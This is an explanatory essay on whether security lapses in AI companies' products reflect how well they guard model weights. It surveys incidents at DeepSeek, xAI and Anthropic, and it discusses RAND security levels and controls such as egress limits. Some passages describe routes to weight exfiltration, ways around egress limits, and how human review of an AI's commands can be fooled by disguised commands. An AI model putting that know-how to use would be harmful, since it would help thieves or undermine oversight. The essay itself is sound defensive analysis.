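# Do application-layer security lapses show how well AI developers protect model weights?

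## What are model weights, and what counts as an application-layer lapse?

Model weights are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of them, arranged in matrices. When a user types a question, software turns the words into numbers, multiplies those numbers by the matrices and turns the result back into words. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the company that trained it.

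The developers of the most capable models mostly keep their weights private, on systems that outsiders cannot inspect. Outsiders can inspect a company's products, such as its apps, websites and published code. Occasionally someone finds a security lapse in one of these, such as a database open to the internet or a working access key in public code. People then cite the lapse as a reason to doubt that the company can protect its weights, which are its most valuable files.

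*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, is a clear example of the argument. It describes three incidents from March and April 2026 at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. A misconfigured content system leaked news of an unreleased model, the company accidentally exposed the source code of its coding tool, and unauthorised users reached the new model through a contractor's access. The essay says these lapses "demonstrate a low baseline security posture" and calls for stronger protection of internal models against theft. None of the incidents, as the essay describes them, involved a theft of weights.

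### Why a copy is worth stealing

Training a model costs far more than copying its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A rival rebuilding such a model needs the computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements that went into it. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only theLLM's architecture (the structure into which the weights fit) and the computing power to run it, which the report put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

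Developers also can't supervise how a stolen copy is used. They train their models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how customers use them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, note that a thief could remove the safeguards and would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that give developers reason to be careful. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that a foreign adversary with stolen weights could eliminate a country's technological lead, which might amount to years.

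Developers have other secrets, chiefly their training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up report, compares the theft of methods with the theft of weights. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once. A stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but it can be reused for later models. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, so a developer has some chance of noticing while a thief copies them, whereas a valuable method may fit into a few lines of code or a conversation at a party. A careless leak of documents or chat messages is therefore a far more plausible way to lose a method than to lose a model.

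### Where the copies are

A developer has many copies of its weights. During training, they are held in the memory of a cluster, a large group of chips working together, which periodically saves copies, called checkpoints, to storage. After training, other servers load copies to answer users, and researchers load others to adjust the model or study it. RAND named five environments in which models need protection: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, the public API (the interface through which customers' programs send requests) and on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises.

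Some copies have ended up in less formal places. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, mentioned researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected developers to cut that practice back until the weights stayed inside data centres. Others sit with business partners. A critic of Anthropic argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a team at Google or Amazon could get at Claude's weights, and that the deal to host Claude in Microsoft's data centres made the exposure worse. (The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public framework for managing catastrophic risks.)

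Most of the developer's own copies of the weights are in its research infrastructure: the clusters, storage and internal tools it uses to train, test and store its models. A typical example is the storage system that receives checkpoints from a training run. The application layer is everything the developer uses to serve and support its products, including apps, websites, logs, databases, public code and customers' keys. A typical example is the database that stores users' conversations with a chatbot, which need not contain weights or run on the same machine as any system that does.

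The servers that run the model for users are a borderline case because they must hold the weights and also accept requests that originate on the open internet. RAND noted that commercial models must be constantly available online, which limits how far a developer can isolate them.

A lapse is a preventable failure of basic security, such as a database without a password or a key published by mistake. A break-in by an intelligence agency through a software flaw that nobody else knows about is not a lapse, because ordinary care would not have stopped it. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards, is not a lapse either, because it changes what the model will answer but gives nobody access to the company's systems.

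### RAND's scale

Most of the current vocabulary for discussing weight security comes from RAND's 2024 report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at weights, in nine categories. The vectors include unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. The experts estimated how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker. The report defines a security level for each class, which is the protection a system needs against those attackers.

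| Level | What a system at this level stops | Rough resources of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | It can likely stop amateurs, including hobbyists and wholly untargeted mass attacks. | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | It can likely stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target. | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | It can likely stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
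| SL4 | It can likely stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups. | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | It could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Its experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

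Each level on this scale applies to a system, so one company may run systems at several levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use one set of levels for weights and another for algorithmic insights, and allow that a developer might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. By the same reasoning, a developer could protect its weights against organised crime while running a chatbot database that an amateur could break into.

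Parts of RAND's framework link application-layer lapses to the security of model weights. Its benchmark for each security level covers the rest of the company's network as well as the weights. The requirements are basic, such as strong passwords, prompt software updates and, at SL2, staff training on configuration errors. Three of the 38 attack vectors closely match application-layer lapses: exposed credentials, incorrect configuration, and additional, less secure copies of sensitive data. RAND also warned that strength against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. For example, a thief can take a forgotten copy of the weights from a badly secured server, however well the main copy is protected.

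Developers now use the scale mostly to state aims. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows the goals of RAND's levels but leaves out the lists of concrete measures, which RAND itself did not present as a complete standard. It also defines its own "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. It recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI research. It recommends SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, but says the whole field must adopt it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research institute GovAI on the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the company now similarly argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them. GovAI gives a RAND security level as an example. *SL5 Standard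 for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements, written with help from security staff at the leading developers, that are meant to let a developer reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if it chose to.

Estimates of developers' current security levels are mostly informed guesswork. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much lower, and added that none of this was public. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at broadly SL3 a year later. That estimate is hard to square with the essay's remark about a low baseline, since a system at SL3 can likely stop a criminal syndicate. Perhaps the estimate is too generous, or perhaps the lapses reveal less about the security of the weights than the author supposes. The author may also mean only that SL3 is low for models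 this dangerous, but then the lapses are not needed to make the argument.

### Three senses of "predict"

Part of the trouble is that "lapses predict weak weight security" can mean several things, which call for different evidence.

An application-layer lapse can matter to weight security by opening a route to the weights. An exposed key might unlock the storage where checkpoints are kept, or an intruder might start in a customer database and move through other systems to reach them, which is known as lateral movement. Whether such a route exists depends on how the company has connected its systems, so the evidence has to be specific to that company: what the exposed system held, what its keys opened, and whether the network allowed access from there to the research systems. Records of past intrusions also help if they show attackers moving between these systems. RAND used a similar test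 when it scored attacks. Running code on an arbitrary company device with no useful permissions did not count as a success, but a step that brought the attacker closer to the weights did, even if many steps remained. Once the developer has cancelled an exposed key and established that nobody used it, the lapse no longer threatens the weights in this way.

A lapse can also share a cause with weak weight protection, such as a developer rewarding speed over care or having too few security engineers. The lapse could then be a sign of weak weight protection even if the exposed database connects to nothing important, and repairing the database would not fix the shared cause. Experts interviewed by RAND lend this idea some support. They agreed overwhelmingly on the importance of modern, well-implemented security foundations, without which a security team struggles to control or monitor anything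 else. Better evidence would come from inside the companies, such as whether the same people, tools and rules govern the products and the weights, and whether auditors who find carelessness in one department also find it in others. That evidence might not show a link. A developer with too few security engineers might put all of them on the weights and leave the website to whoever built it, in which case thin staffing would lead to insecure databases but not to poorly guarded weights.

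The weakest claim is only that developers with more visible lapses tend to protect their weights worse, for reasons nobody has identified. An insurer could use such a correlation without understanding it. Establishing it, however, would require data from many companies, including a count of lapses at each and an independent measure of how well each protects its most important assets. There are too few leading AI developers for this, and they disclose too little about how they protect their weights. The nearest substitute is evidence from other industries, where researchers can compare outward signs of poor security with the breaches that followed. Even a real correlation would need careful interpretation, because more people look for flaws in famous companies, so the number of reported lapses partly reflects how famous a company is.

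### Developers that publish their weights

All of this assumes that the developer wants to keep its weights private, but some developers publish them. Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen models and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights and run the model. RAND excluded such models because securing particular copies of something already public has no value. The database that DeepSeek left open in January 2025, perhaps the most familiar lapse, could not have endangered R1's weights, because DeepSeek had already released them.

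Once a developer has published a model's weights, only its unreleased models are left to steal, such as the next model while it is still in training or an internal version without safeguards. If the developer publishes each model soon after finishing it, a thief gains a head start, plus whatever the developer never meant to release. Some companies publish only some of their models. OpenAI, for example, published the weights of two models in August 2025 and keeps those of its leading models private, so a lapse there could matter a great deal for one model and not at all for another.

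## What have the best-known lapses exposed?

Most of the argument about careless AI developers rests on a handful of cases from 2025 and 2026. Only one of these lapses is likely to have given outsiders a way to download private weights, and the company involved remains anonymous. The others exposed conversations, documents or source code, or let outsiders use a model.

### DeepSeek's open database

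In January 2025, as DeepSeek's R1 model was attracting attention around the world, the cloud-security company Wiz checked how well DeepSeek had secured the systems it exposed to the internet. Wiz later reported that its researchers first found about 30 DeepSeek subdomains, the separate addresses under a company's main web address. Most led to public pages, such as the chatbot and the documentation for programmers. The researchers then looked beyond the two ports (numbered channels through which a server accepts connections) that websites normally use. Within minutes of starting the search, they had found a database on two of the addresses that required no password. It was built with ClickHouse, software that companies often use to store and search logs.

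ClickHouse includes a web page where visitors can run queries. The researchers used it to list the database's tables. One table contained more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January. The entries included users' conversations in plain text, API keys, references to DeepSeek's internal interfaces and the directory structure of its servers.

Wiz saw that much directly, but it inferred the rest of its warning. ClickHouse can read files on the machine where it runs, so an attacker might have been able to take passwords and other local files, depending on how DeepSeek had configured the software. Wiz also mentioned "potential privilege escalation", meaning that an intruder might have gained broader access to DeepSeek's systems. It tested neither possibility, because its researchers chose on ethical grounds not to run intrusive queries. Even the full control of the database that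 Fortune (2025) reported was something Wiz inferred from being able to run queries without a password. That inference is fairly safe, and much safer than the one about stealing files.

According to CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet*, DeepSeek secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz. DeepSeek did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment, so there is no company account to compare with Wiz's. Wiz did not establish how long the database had been open or whether anyone else had found it first. The oldest log entry doesn't show when the exposure began, since DeepSeek could have opened the database after that date, or opened it earlier and deleted the older logs.

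R1's weights were already public, so only DeepSeek's unreleased models were at risk, and Wiz reported none in the database. To reach one, an intruder would have needed a password or key from this server that also worked wherever DeepSeek stored its models. The lapse was serious for DeepSeek's users, but Wiz did not say what any of the exposed keys opened, so it is unclear whether they could have helped an intruder reach the weights.

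Wiz concluded from the episode that many AI companies had grown into providers of critical infrastructure without the security such providers normally have. One database at one company is weak evidence for so broad a claim, but Wiz collected much more evidence later that year.

### Secrets in the code of leading AI companies

For its *Exposure Report* (November 2025), Wiz searched GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code, for secrets belonging to companies in the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. A script that uses an online service usually needs a key, and programmers can easily upload the key with the script.

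GitHub and many commercial tools already scan for such mistakes, so Wiz looked in places they tend to miss. It searched the whole history of each project, because a key that a programmer deletes from the current version remains in earlier ones. It also searched forks (copies of a project that someone makes to change it), including deleted forks, as well as the logs of automated jobs and the short code snippets that GitHub calls gists.

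Wiz searched beyond the companies' official accounts, starting with the people GitHub publicly lists as members of each organisation. It then added people who followed the organisation, contributed to its code, had its name in their profiles or used matching accounts on related sites, and checked which of them belonged to it. It also looked for types of key that older scanners do not recognise, many of them from AI services.

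Wiz found at least one verified secret for 65% of the companies. ("Verified" usually means that the scanner has confirmed that the key works.) The percentage is based on slightly fewer than 50 companies, because Wiz left out the few with no presence on GitHub. Wiz did not say how many it left out, but if it left out four, 65% is about 30 companies.

This figure is easy to overinterpret. It counts companies with at least one leak, so a firm where one employee forgot one key in a personal project counts the same as a firm that leaked dozens, and it doesn't reflect what the keys gave access to. The list also mixes different kinds of company. It includes Anthropic, but also Glean, which sells software for searching a company's documents, and Crusoe, which builds data centres. It excludes Google and Meta because it covers only private companies. Still, leaks are so common on the list that having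 one does little to distinguish a company from its peers.

The amount of code a company published didn't reliably indicate whether it had leaked anything. The smallest company with a leak had 14 members on GitHub and no public repositories (a repository is a project's folder of code and its history). Presumably the secret was in an employee's own account or in something deleted. The largest company without a leak had 60 public repositories and 28 members. Wiz had hypothesized that any AI company with a big enough presence on GitHub "DEFINITELY" has exposed secrets, and it took this company as evidence that good management can prevent them. That may be right, but one of the 16 or so companies without leaks had to be the largest, and with 60 repositories it could also have been lucky.

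Wiz named two of the companies that leaked. LangChain, which makes tools for building applications on top of language models, had published keys to its own monitoring service. Some of these keys allowed the holder to manage the company's account and list its members, which would help an attacker choose whom to target. ElevenLabs, which generates synthetic speech, had left a key to its own service in a configuration file. Both companies fixed the problem promptly, but almost half of Wiz's warnings either never reached the company concerned or got no reply.

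The most important example for model weights involved a company that did not let Wiz name it. In a deleted fork, Wiz found a token for Hugging Face, a website where developers store and share models. The token gave access to about 1,000 of the company's private models. Anyone with a token that can read a private Hugging Face repository can normally download everything in it, which for a model usually includes the weights. Wiz did not report downloading any. It also found employees' keys to Weights & Biases, a service that mainly records the progress of training runs. Those keys exposed the training data for many private models.

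In this case, a key in public code gave direct access to research infrastructure, which shows that an ordinary lapse can open such a route. The case is weaker evidence about the developers of the most capable models. A company with 1,000 models on Hugging Face probably has many small or experimental ones, and Wiz did not indicate how valuable these models were. A leading developer would be more likely to keep its best model in its own storage, which a Hugging Face token would not unlock.

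Wiz sells security software, and it advised AI companies to scan their code for secrets. Its commercial interest is a better reason to doubt how serious Wiz says the problem is than to doubt its count, since anyone with a key can test whether it works.

### xAI's keys, and the difference between using a model and holding its weights

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, had lost control of keys in much the same way earlier in 2025. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a news site about computer crime, a member of xAI's technical staff published code on GitHub that included a key to the company's API. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys drew attention to it. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for secrets, then examined what the key could do.

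It gave access to at least 60 unreleased or fine-tuned (further trained for a particular purpose) xAI models. They included an unreleased version of Grok, a development model and a model named "tweet-rejector". Others appeared to have been trained on internal data from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Musk's other companies.

The key was still valid on 30 April, about two months after GitGuardian's automatic system alerted the employee on 2 March. When GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly that day, the team told it to submit the matter to xAI's bug bounty programme, through which outsiders report flaws. A few hours later the code disappeared from GitHub. xAI did not respond to KrebsOnSecurity's request for comment. Caturegli blamed weak key management and too little internal monitoring. The delay is stronger evidence for his view than the original slip, since anyone can upload the wrong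 file, but a company that tracked its keys would have had two months to notice this one. In xAI's defence, the March warning went to the employee, who may never have passed it on.

On July 13, an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the US government's cost-cutting body, published a script containing another xAI key. He had previously worked for several of Musk's companies. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the key gave access to at least 52 models, the newest of which was four days old, and that it still worked after the script was removed from GitHub. Caturegli spoke of "a broken security culture", but it is unclear whose culture he meant. The July article described the person behind the first leak as another DOGE employee, while the May article had described them as an xAI employee. Both descriptions could be true of the same person.

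The keys let people use 60 private models but not copy their weights. An API key identifies the sender of a request. xAI's servers run the model on the text the sender submits and return its answer, while the weights stay in the servers' memory. To copy the weights, an intruder would need permission to read the files where xAI stores them, or control of a machine that has loaded them. GitGuardian described neither kind of access, and KrebsOnSecurity wrote in its summaries of the two leaks that the keys let people "query" the models or "interact directly with" them.

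The developer can cancel a leaked key, which ends the access at once. It can also check its records to see what the intruder asked, and any filters on requests continue to work. None of this is possible with a stolen copy of the weights. Access to a model can help someone imitate it by collecting many of its answers and training another model on them, a method called distillation. But this produces a different model, and the many requests it requires go through the developer's servers, where the developer may notice them.

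An outsider who uses a private model can still do harm. Caturegli warned that models trained on a company's internal data might reveal some of it in their answers. An unreleased model may also lack safeguards that the developer plans to add before release. Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's chief marketing officer, suggested that an attacker might also alter a model for their own purposes or plant code in the company's supply chain. GitGuardian's statements about the key's permissions don't explain how its holder would have done either.

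The harm from a leaked key can therefore range from minor to catastrophic, depending on the service that accepts it. Headlines could describe both the Hugging Face token in Wiz's survey and xAI's keys as leaked keys to private models, but the token was for a service that distributes files, while xAI's keys were for one that returns only answers.

### Anthropic's unpublished files and source code

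Anthropic had two lapses within a week in March 2026. Neither involved a leaked key.

On 26 March, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that anyone who knew how to query the system behind Anthropic's website could retrieve unpublished material from it. The company kept the site's text, images and documents in a central store that required no login. The software made each file public unless someone marked it private, and nobody had done so for many files. Quartz credited the discovery to Nolan, a reporter at Fortune, who then asked two security researchers to assess the material. One of them, Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, counted close to 3,000 files that had not appeared on Anthropic's public sites.

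Many of the files were leftovers from old blog posts, such as banners and logos. The more sensitive ones included a draft announcement describing Claude Mythos, an unreleased model that Anthropic considered the most capable it had trained. They also included details of a private retreat in Britain for the heads of large European companies, and an image whose title referred to an employee's parental leave.

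Anthropic closed the store after Fortune told it of the problem, and attributed the exposure to human error in configuring an external tool. It said the files "did not involve our core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data, or security architecture". The company had every reason to play the matter down, but the nature of the files supports its account, since they were what one would expect to find behind a blog. How long they had been open is unknown. Nolan called the exposure a significant security lapse, and also listed other companies that had accidentally exposed unreleased material through their websites, including Apple, Google and Nintendo.

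The second lapse, on 31 March, exposed the source code of Claude Code, a program that lets Claude write and edit software on a customer's computer. Anthropic distributes it through npm, a public registry where programmers download packages of JavaScript code. Developers usually compress such code before publishing it, removing the comments and replacing meaningful names with short ones. For debugging, they can generate a source map, a file that links the compressed code back to the original and is supposed to stay private.

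Anthropic accidentally included a source map file in a version of Claude Code that it published on npm. VentureBeat gave the file's size as 59.8 megabytes. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), the file pointed to an archive of the original code in Anthropic's cloud storage, which anyone could download. The archive contained about 1,900 files and more than 512,000 lines. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, posted the discovery on X, and within hours people had copied the code to many places on GitHub. Anthropic replaced the affected version on npm with a cleaned-up one, according to heise online's *Claude Code unintentionally open source*, but by then it was too late to contain the leak.

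The error was small, according to InfoQ. Bun, which Claude Code runs on, creates source maps unless a developer turns the feature off. One line in a configuration file would have kept the map out of the package, and a standard npm command would have shown the package's contents before publication.

Readers of the code found about 40 tools that Claude can use, each with its own permission check, and several features that Anthropic had not announced. One feature lets Claude Code work in the background while the user is away. Another instructs Claude not to reveal internal code names or unreleased version numbers when it contributes to public projects. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the product roadmap was the most valuable part of the leak for competitors.

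People disagreed about how much damage the leak did. A commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that anyone who seriously wanted the code already had it, in compressed form, on their own computer. That is largely true, although the original names and comments make half a million lines far easier to understand. Roy Paz of the security company LayerX, who reviewed the leak for Fortune, gave a more worrying interpretation. He thought the code might reveal how Anthropic's internal interfaces and processes work, and that sophisticated attackers could learn from this how the company deploys its models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). Such knowledge might help someone plan an attack, but it would not give them access to anything. Nolan also noted that the leak did not expose Claude's weights. The weights are not part of Claude Code, which runs on the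 customer's machine and sends its requests to models on Anthropic's servers.

Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said that it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Nobody broke in. ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated* includes a fuller explanation from Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. Cherny traced the leak to a manual step in the release process and said that the fault in such cases lies with the process, the culture or the infrastructure, never with one person.

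Paz thought somebody had skipped the normal safeguards, but Anthropic denied this. If Anthropic is right, the normal safeguards failed to catch a source map in a public package. That is arguably the more embarrassing explanation, because Anthropic had probably made the same mistake before.

Nolan reported that in February 2025 an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code and information about how the tool connected to Anthropic's internal systems, and that Anthropic then withdrew it. Axios described the 2026 leak as the second in just over a year, which fits that date. InfoQ also reported that versions from 2025 had contained full source maps, so both leaks seem to have happened the same way. These accounts agree, though they all appeared after the second leak and may draw on one another. Anthropic's statement to the press did not address the earlier leak.

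InfoQ added that the 2026 leak was reportedly the third of its kind. There was probably one earlier leak, but the evidence for another is much weaker. *Claude Code source code leaked again via npm source map* (CodePawl, 2026), a short post on a site for programmers, dates the additional leak to about September 2025 but offers nothing to support the claim.

### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

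A few weeks after the draft announcement came to light, outsiders were using the model itself. Anthropic had decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because it was too good at finding software flaws. It first offered the model to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could strengthen their security. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing documents and a person familiar with the matter, reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced this plan and had used the model regularly since.

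Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, summarised how the group got access to the model. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and so had some legitimate access. The group then guessed the model's location, which according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* meant its web address. They could guess well because they knew how Anthropic had handled earlier models from data that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps AI companies train their models.

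The reports point to Mercor, rather than the lapses in March, as what helped the group. Information stolen from one supplier gave no access by itself, but it became useful when combined with a login at another. Paz had worried that attackers might use the Claude Code leak in the same way.

Like the holders of xAI's keys, the group gained the use of a model. They could put questions to Mythos and read its answers on a system that Anthropic or its supplier could shut off. No report suggests that they copied the weights, or that the contractor's access extended to the files containing them. Bloomberg reported that they had not used the model for cyberattacks. However, Anthropic was withholding Mythos because of what people might do with it, so unauthorised use was itself the danger, and the restriction could fail without the weights leaking.

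Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the activity went beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. That is mildly reassuring, but the investigation had only just started, and the company had apparently failed to notice the unauthorised users since launch day.

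David Lindner, the chief information security officer of the software-security company Contrast Security, was not surprised. As Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, Lindner estimated that thousands of people at the 40 companies could use the model, which made a leak almost inevitable. He also concluded that if a random group on Discord (a chat platform) had got in, "it's already been breached by China". This was a guess, and "breached" could mean either gaining access to the model or copying its weights. Given how many people could use Mythos, a capable intelligence service could quite possibly have found a way to send it questions. But presumably far fewer people had permission to read the weight files, so the number of users doesn't show how well Anthropic protected them.

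*Closing the AI Security Gap* treated Anthropic's three incidents as one pattern. All three involved carelessness, but only the unauthorised use of Mythos had any connection with a machine that holds weights, and in that case the outsiders received the model's answers rather than its weights.

The table sets out how each lapse came to light, how long it lasted and how near it came to weights.

| Lapse | What outsiders could get | Who found it | How long it lasted | Did it recur? | How close it came to weights |
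|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: log database without a password, January 2025 | Over a million log entries, including chats and API keys | Wiz, while checking DeepSeek's public systems | Unknown; DeepSeek closed it within hours of the warning | Unknown | Wiz saw no weights. It thought local files might be readable but did not test this. |
| xAI: API keys on GitHub, 2025 | Use of at least 60 private models with the first key and at least 52 models with the second | GitGuardian; Caturegli publicised the first | About two months after the first warning; the second key still worked when the news came out | Yes, in July | The keys allowed queries, with no sign that they allowed copying. |
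| Unnamed company in the AI 50: Hugging Face token in a deleted fork, reported November 2025 | About 1,000 private models | Wiz, in its survey of GitHub | Unknown | Unknown | The token probably allowed downloads of weights; Wiz reported none. |
| Anthropic: unpublished website files, March 2026 | Nearly 3,000 files, including a draft about Mythos | Nolan | Unknown; Anthropic closed the store after Fortune's warning | Unknown | The files came from a website tool and included no weights. |
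| Anthropic: Claude Code source map, March 2026 | More than 512,000 lines of source code | Shou | Copies spread within hours | Probably a repeat of February 2025 | The code included no weights but may describe internal interfaces. |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor, April 2026 | Use of a restricted model | Bloomberg, from a source | From launch day until at least 21 April | Unknown | The users received answers from a running model, with no sign of copying. |

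## How are weights kept apart from product systems, and who has checked?

Weights are unusually easy to protect separately, which is the best reason to doubt that poor product security implies poor weight security. A model's weights are a few very large files that few people ever need to copy, whereas customer data, code and documents sit on many systems and much of the staff needs them every day. A developer can therefore give the weights defences that its website lacks, and an exposed database or a careless software release need not weaken those defences.

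Anthropic has published more than its rivals about how it protects model weights. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 controls that the company added around the release of Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's own tier of protection for models that might help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The ASL-3 security measures aim to stop hackers, criminal groups and corporate spies from stealing the weights, but not governments that target Anthropic specifically. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists ten notable controls on weights. The August edition lists the same ten, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is.

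### Limits on who and what can reach the weights

The simplest control is to keep fewer copies, since a thief needs only the least protected one. RAND's benchmark for its second security level calls for keeping weights on servers and off laptops, which, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, rules out whole categories of attack on staff devices. Anthropic configures its cloud storage so that nobody can write weights to a location outside a defined perimeter. This can stop a thief, and it can also keep a researcher from copying a checkpoint to a convenient folder and forgetting about it.

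Separate accounts and networks make it harder for an intruder in one system to reach another. A company can divide its cloud systems into accounts, each with its own permissions. If the website's database is in one account and the checkpoints are in another, a password stolen from the first should not work in the second. Network segmentation prevents machines in one segment from contacting machines in another unless an administrator has allowed it. Segmentation is the most important control for a lapse like DeepSeek's, where an intruder might have tried to move from the log server to other systems.

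Some employees need to handle weights, and Anthropic requires a second person to approve their access. The employee logs in with a physical security key and explains why they need the weights, and the permission expires automatically. A thief who controls one employee's account must also fool or recruit a colleague. The weak point is that the colleague may not review the request carefully. Anthropic has seen this problem with a different check, in which staff approve commands before Claude runs them on their computers. Almost all the commands are harmless, so people have grown less cautious, and the review appears weak against even simple attempts to disguise a harmful command. Requests for weights are presumably much rarer, which should help.

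A hardware security key is a small device that confirms a user's identity at login. It works only with the genuine web address, so an employee fooled by a fake page can't give away a usable login, as they could with a password or a texted code. Anthropic also accepts logins to systems containing weights only from computers it manages and has approved. It requires users of its most powerful cloud accounts to log in again every hour, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen session.

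Controlling which software runs on staff computers works earlier in an attack. With allowlisting, a computer runs only programs the company has approved, so if an employee opens an infected attachment, the malicious program doesn't start. Anthropic claims only that this control, together with its monitoring software, blocks less sophisticated malware. A more skilled attacker might misuse an approved program, or tamper with one before the company approves it. Anthropic tries to make tampering harder by requiring cryptographic signatures, and in some cases extra reviews, for changes to the code repositories that contain weights or security software.

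The most relevant control for leaked keys restricts where requests can come from. Anthropic rejects operations on sensitive resources that originate outside approved network locations, even when the sender has a valid key, so finding such a key on GitHub would not be enough to use it. The anonymous company in Wiz's survey apparently had no such rule on its Hugging Face account. With one, its leaked token would probably not have endangered the weights.

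### How an egress limit works

These controls are of little use once an intruder is inside the right network with the right permissions. An egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave a network, can still slow the theft because model weights are such large files.

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a model's weights take up 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy them in less than 14 minutes. If the network lets out at most 100 gigabytes a day, the same theft takes

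1,000 gigabytes ÷ 100 gigabytes per day = 10 days.

Compression shortens this, so a thief who can halve the size of the files needs only five days.

The delay helps only if somebody is watching. If the security team has a 20% chance of spotting the copying on any given day, independently of the other days, its chance of spotting it within ten days is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The limit barely delays the theft of small files. At 100 gigabytes a day, the 59.8-megabyte source map that exposed Claude Code could be copied out in under a minute.

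In practice, a limit on outbound data must leave room for legitimate traffic, and a patient thief can try to stay below the rate that triggers an alarm. Nor does it stop someone from carrying out a disk. In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and experimental, and hoped they would eventually make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker already deep inside its systems. In February 2026 it still claimed only that they made copying multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. Anthropic doesn't publish the rates, so outsiders can't calculate how long copying Claude's weights would take. Setting the limits did have a more immediate benefit, because it forced the company to work out how data was leaving its systems, which suggests that it hadn't fully known.

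### Where products and research still meet

Weights can never be fully separated from the product, because the servers that answer customers must hold them, but a developer can put other machines between those servers and the public. In a typical arrangement, a request first reaches a public gateway, which checks the customer's key and passes the text to a server that runs the model. That server accepts connections only from the gateway. An intruder who takes over the gateway might read customers' conversations but would still have to break into the model server to reach the weights. However, the model server still processes text written by customers, and a flaw in the software that does this could let a specially written request run commands on the machine that holds the weights.

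Egress limits can be strict on such machines because answers are small. A server that produces 10,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, sends out about 3.5 gigabytes a day. At that rate, stealing 1 terabyte of weights would take more than nine months. A thief who controlled many servers could do it faster by taking a different part of the weights from each.

Anthropic treats its own products as possible routes to the weights. Its 2025 list of ways to attack includes internet-facing servers, the APIs it uses to host models and badly configured cloud resources. It also hires testers to probe its infrastructure and products for weaknesses that could put the weights at risk. A lapse in a product can therefore matter for the security of the weights. A flaw in the gateway in front of Claude would be serious, but the file store behind Anthropic's blog was much less likely to be connected to anything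 important.

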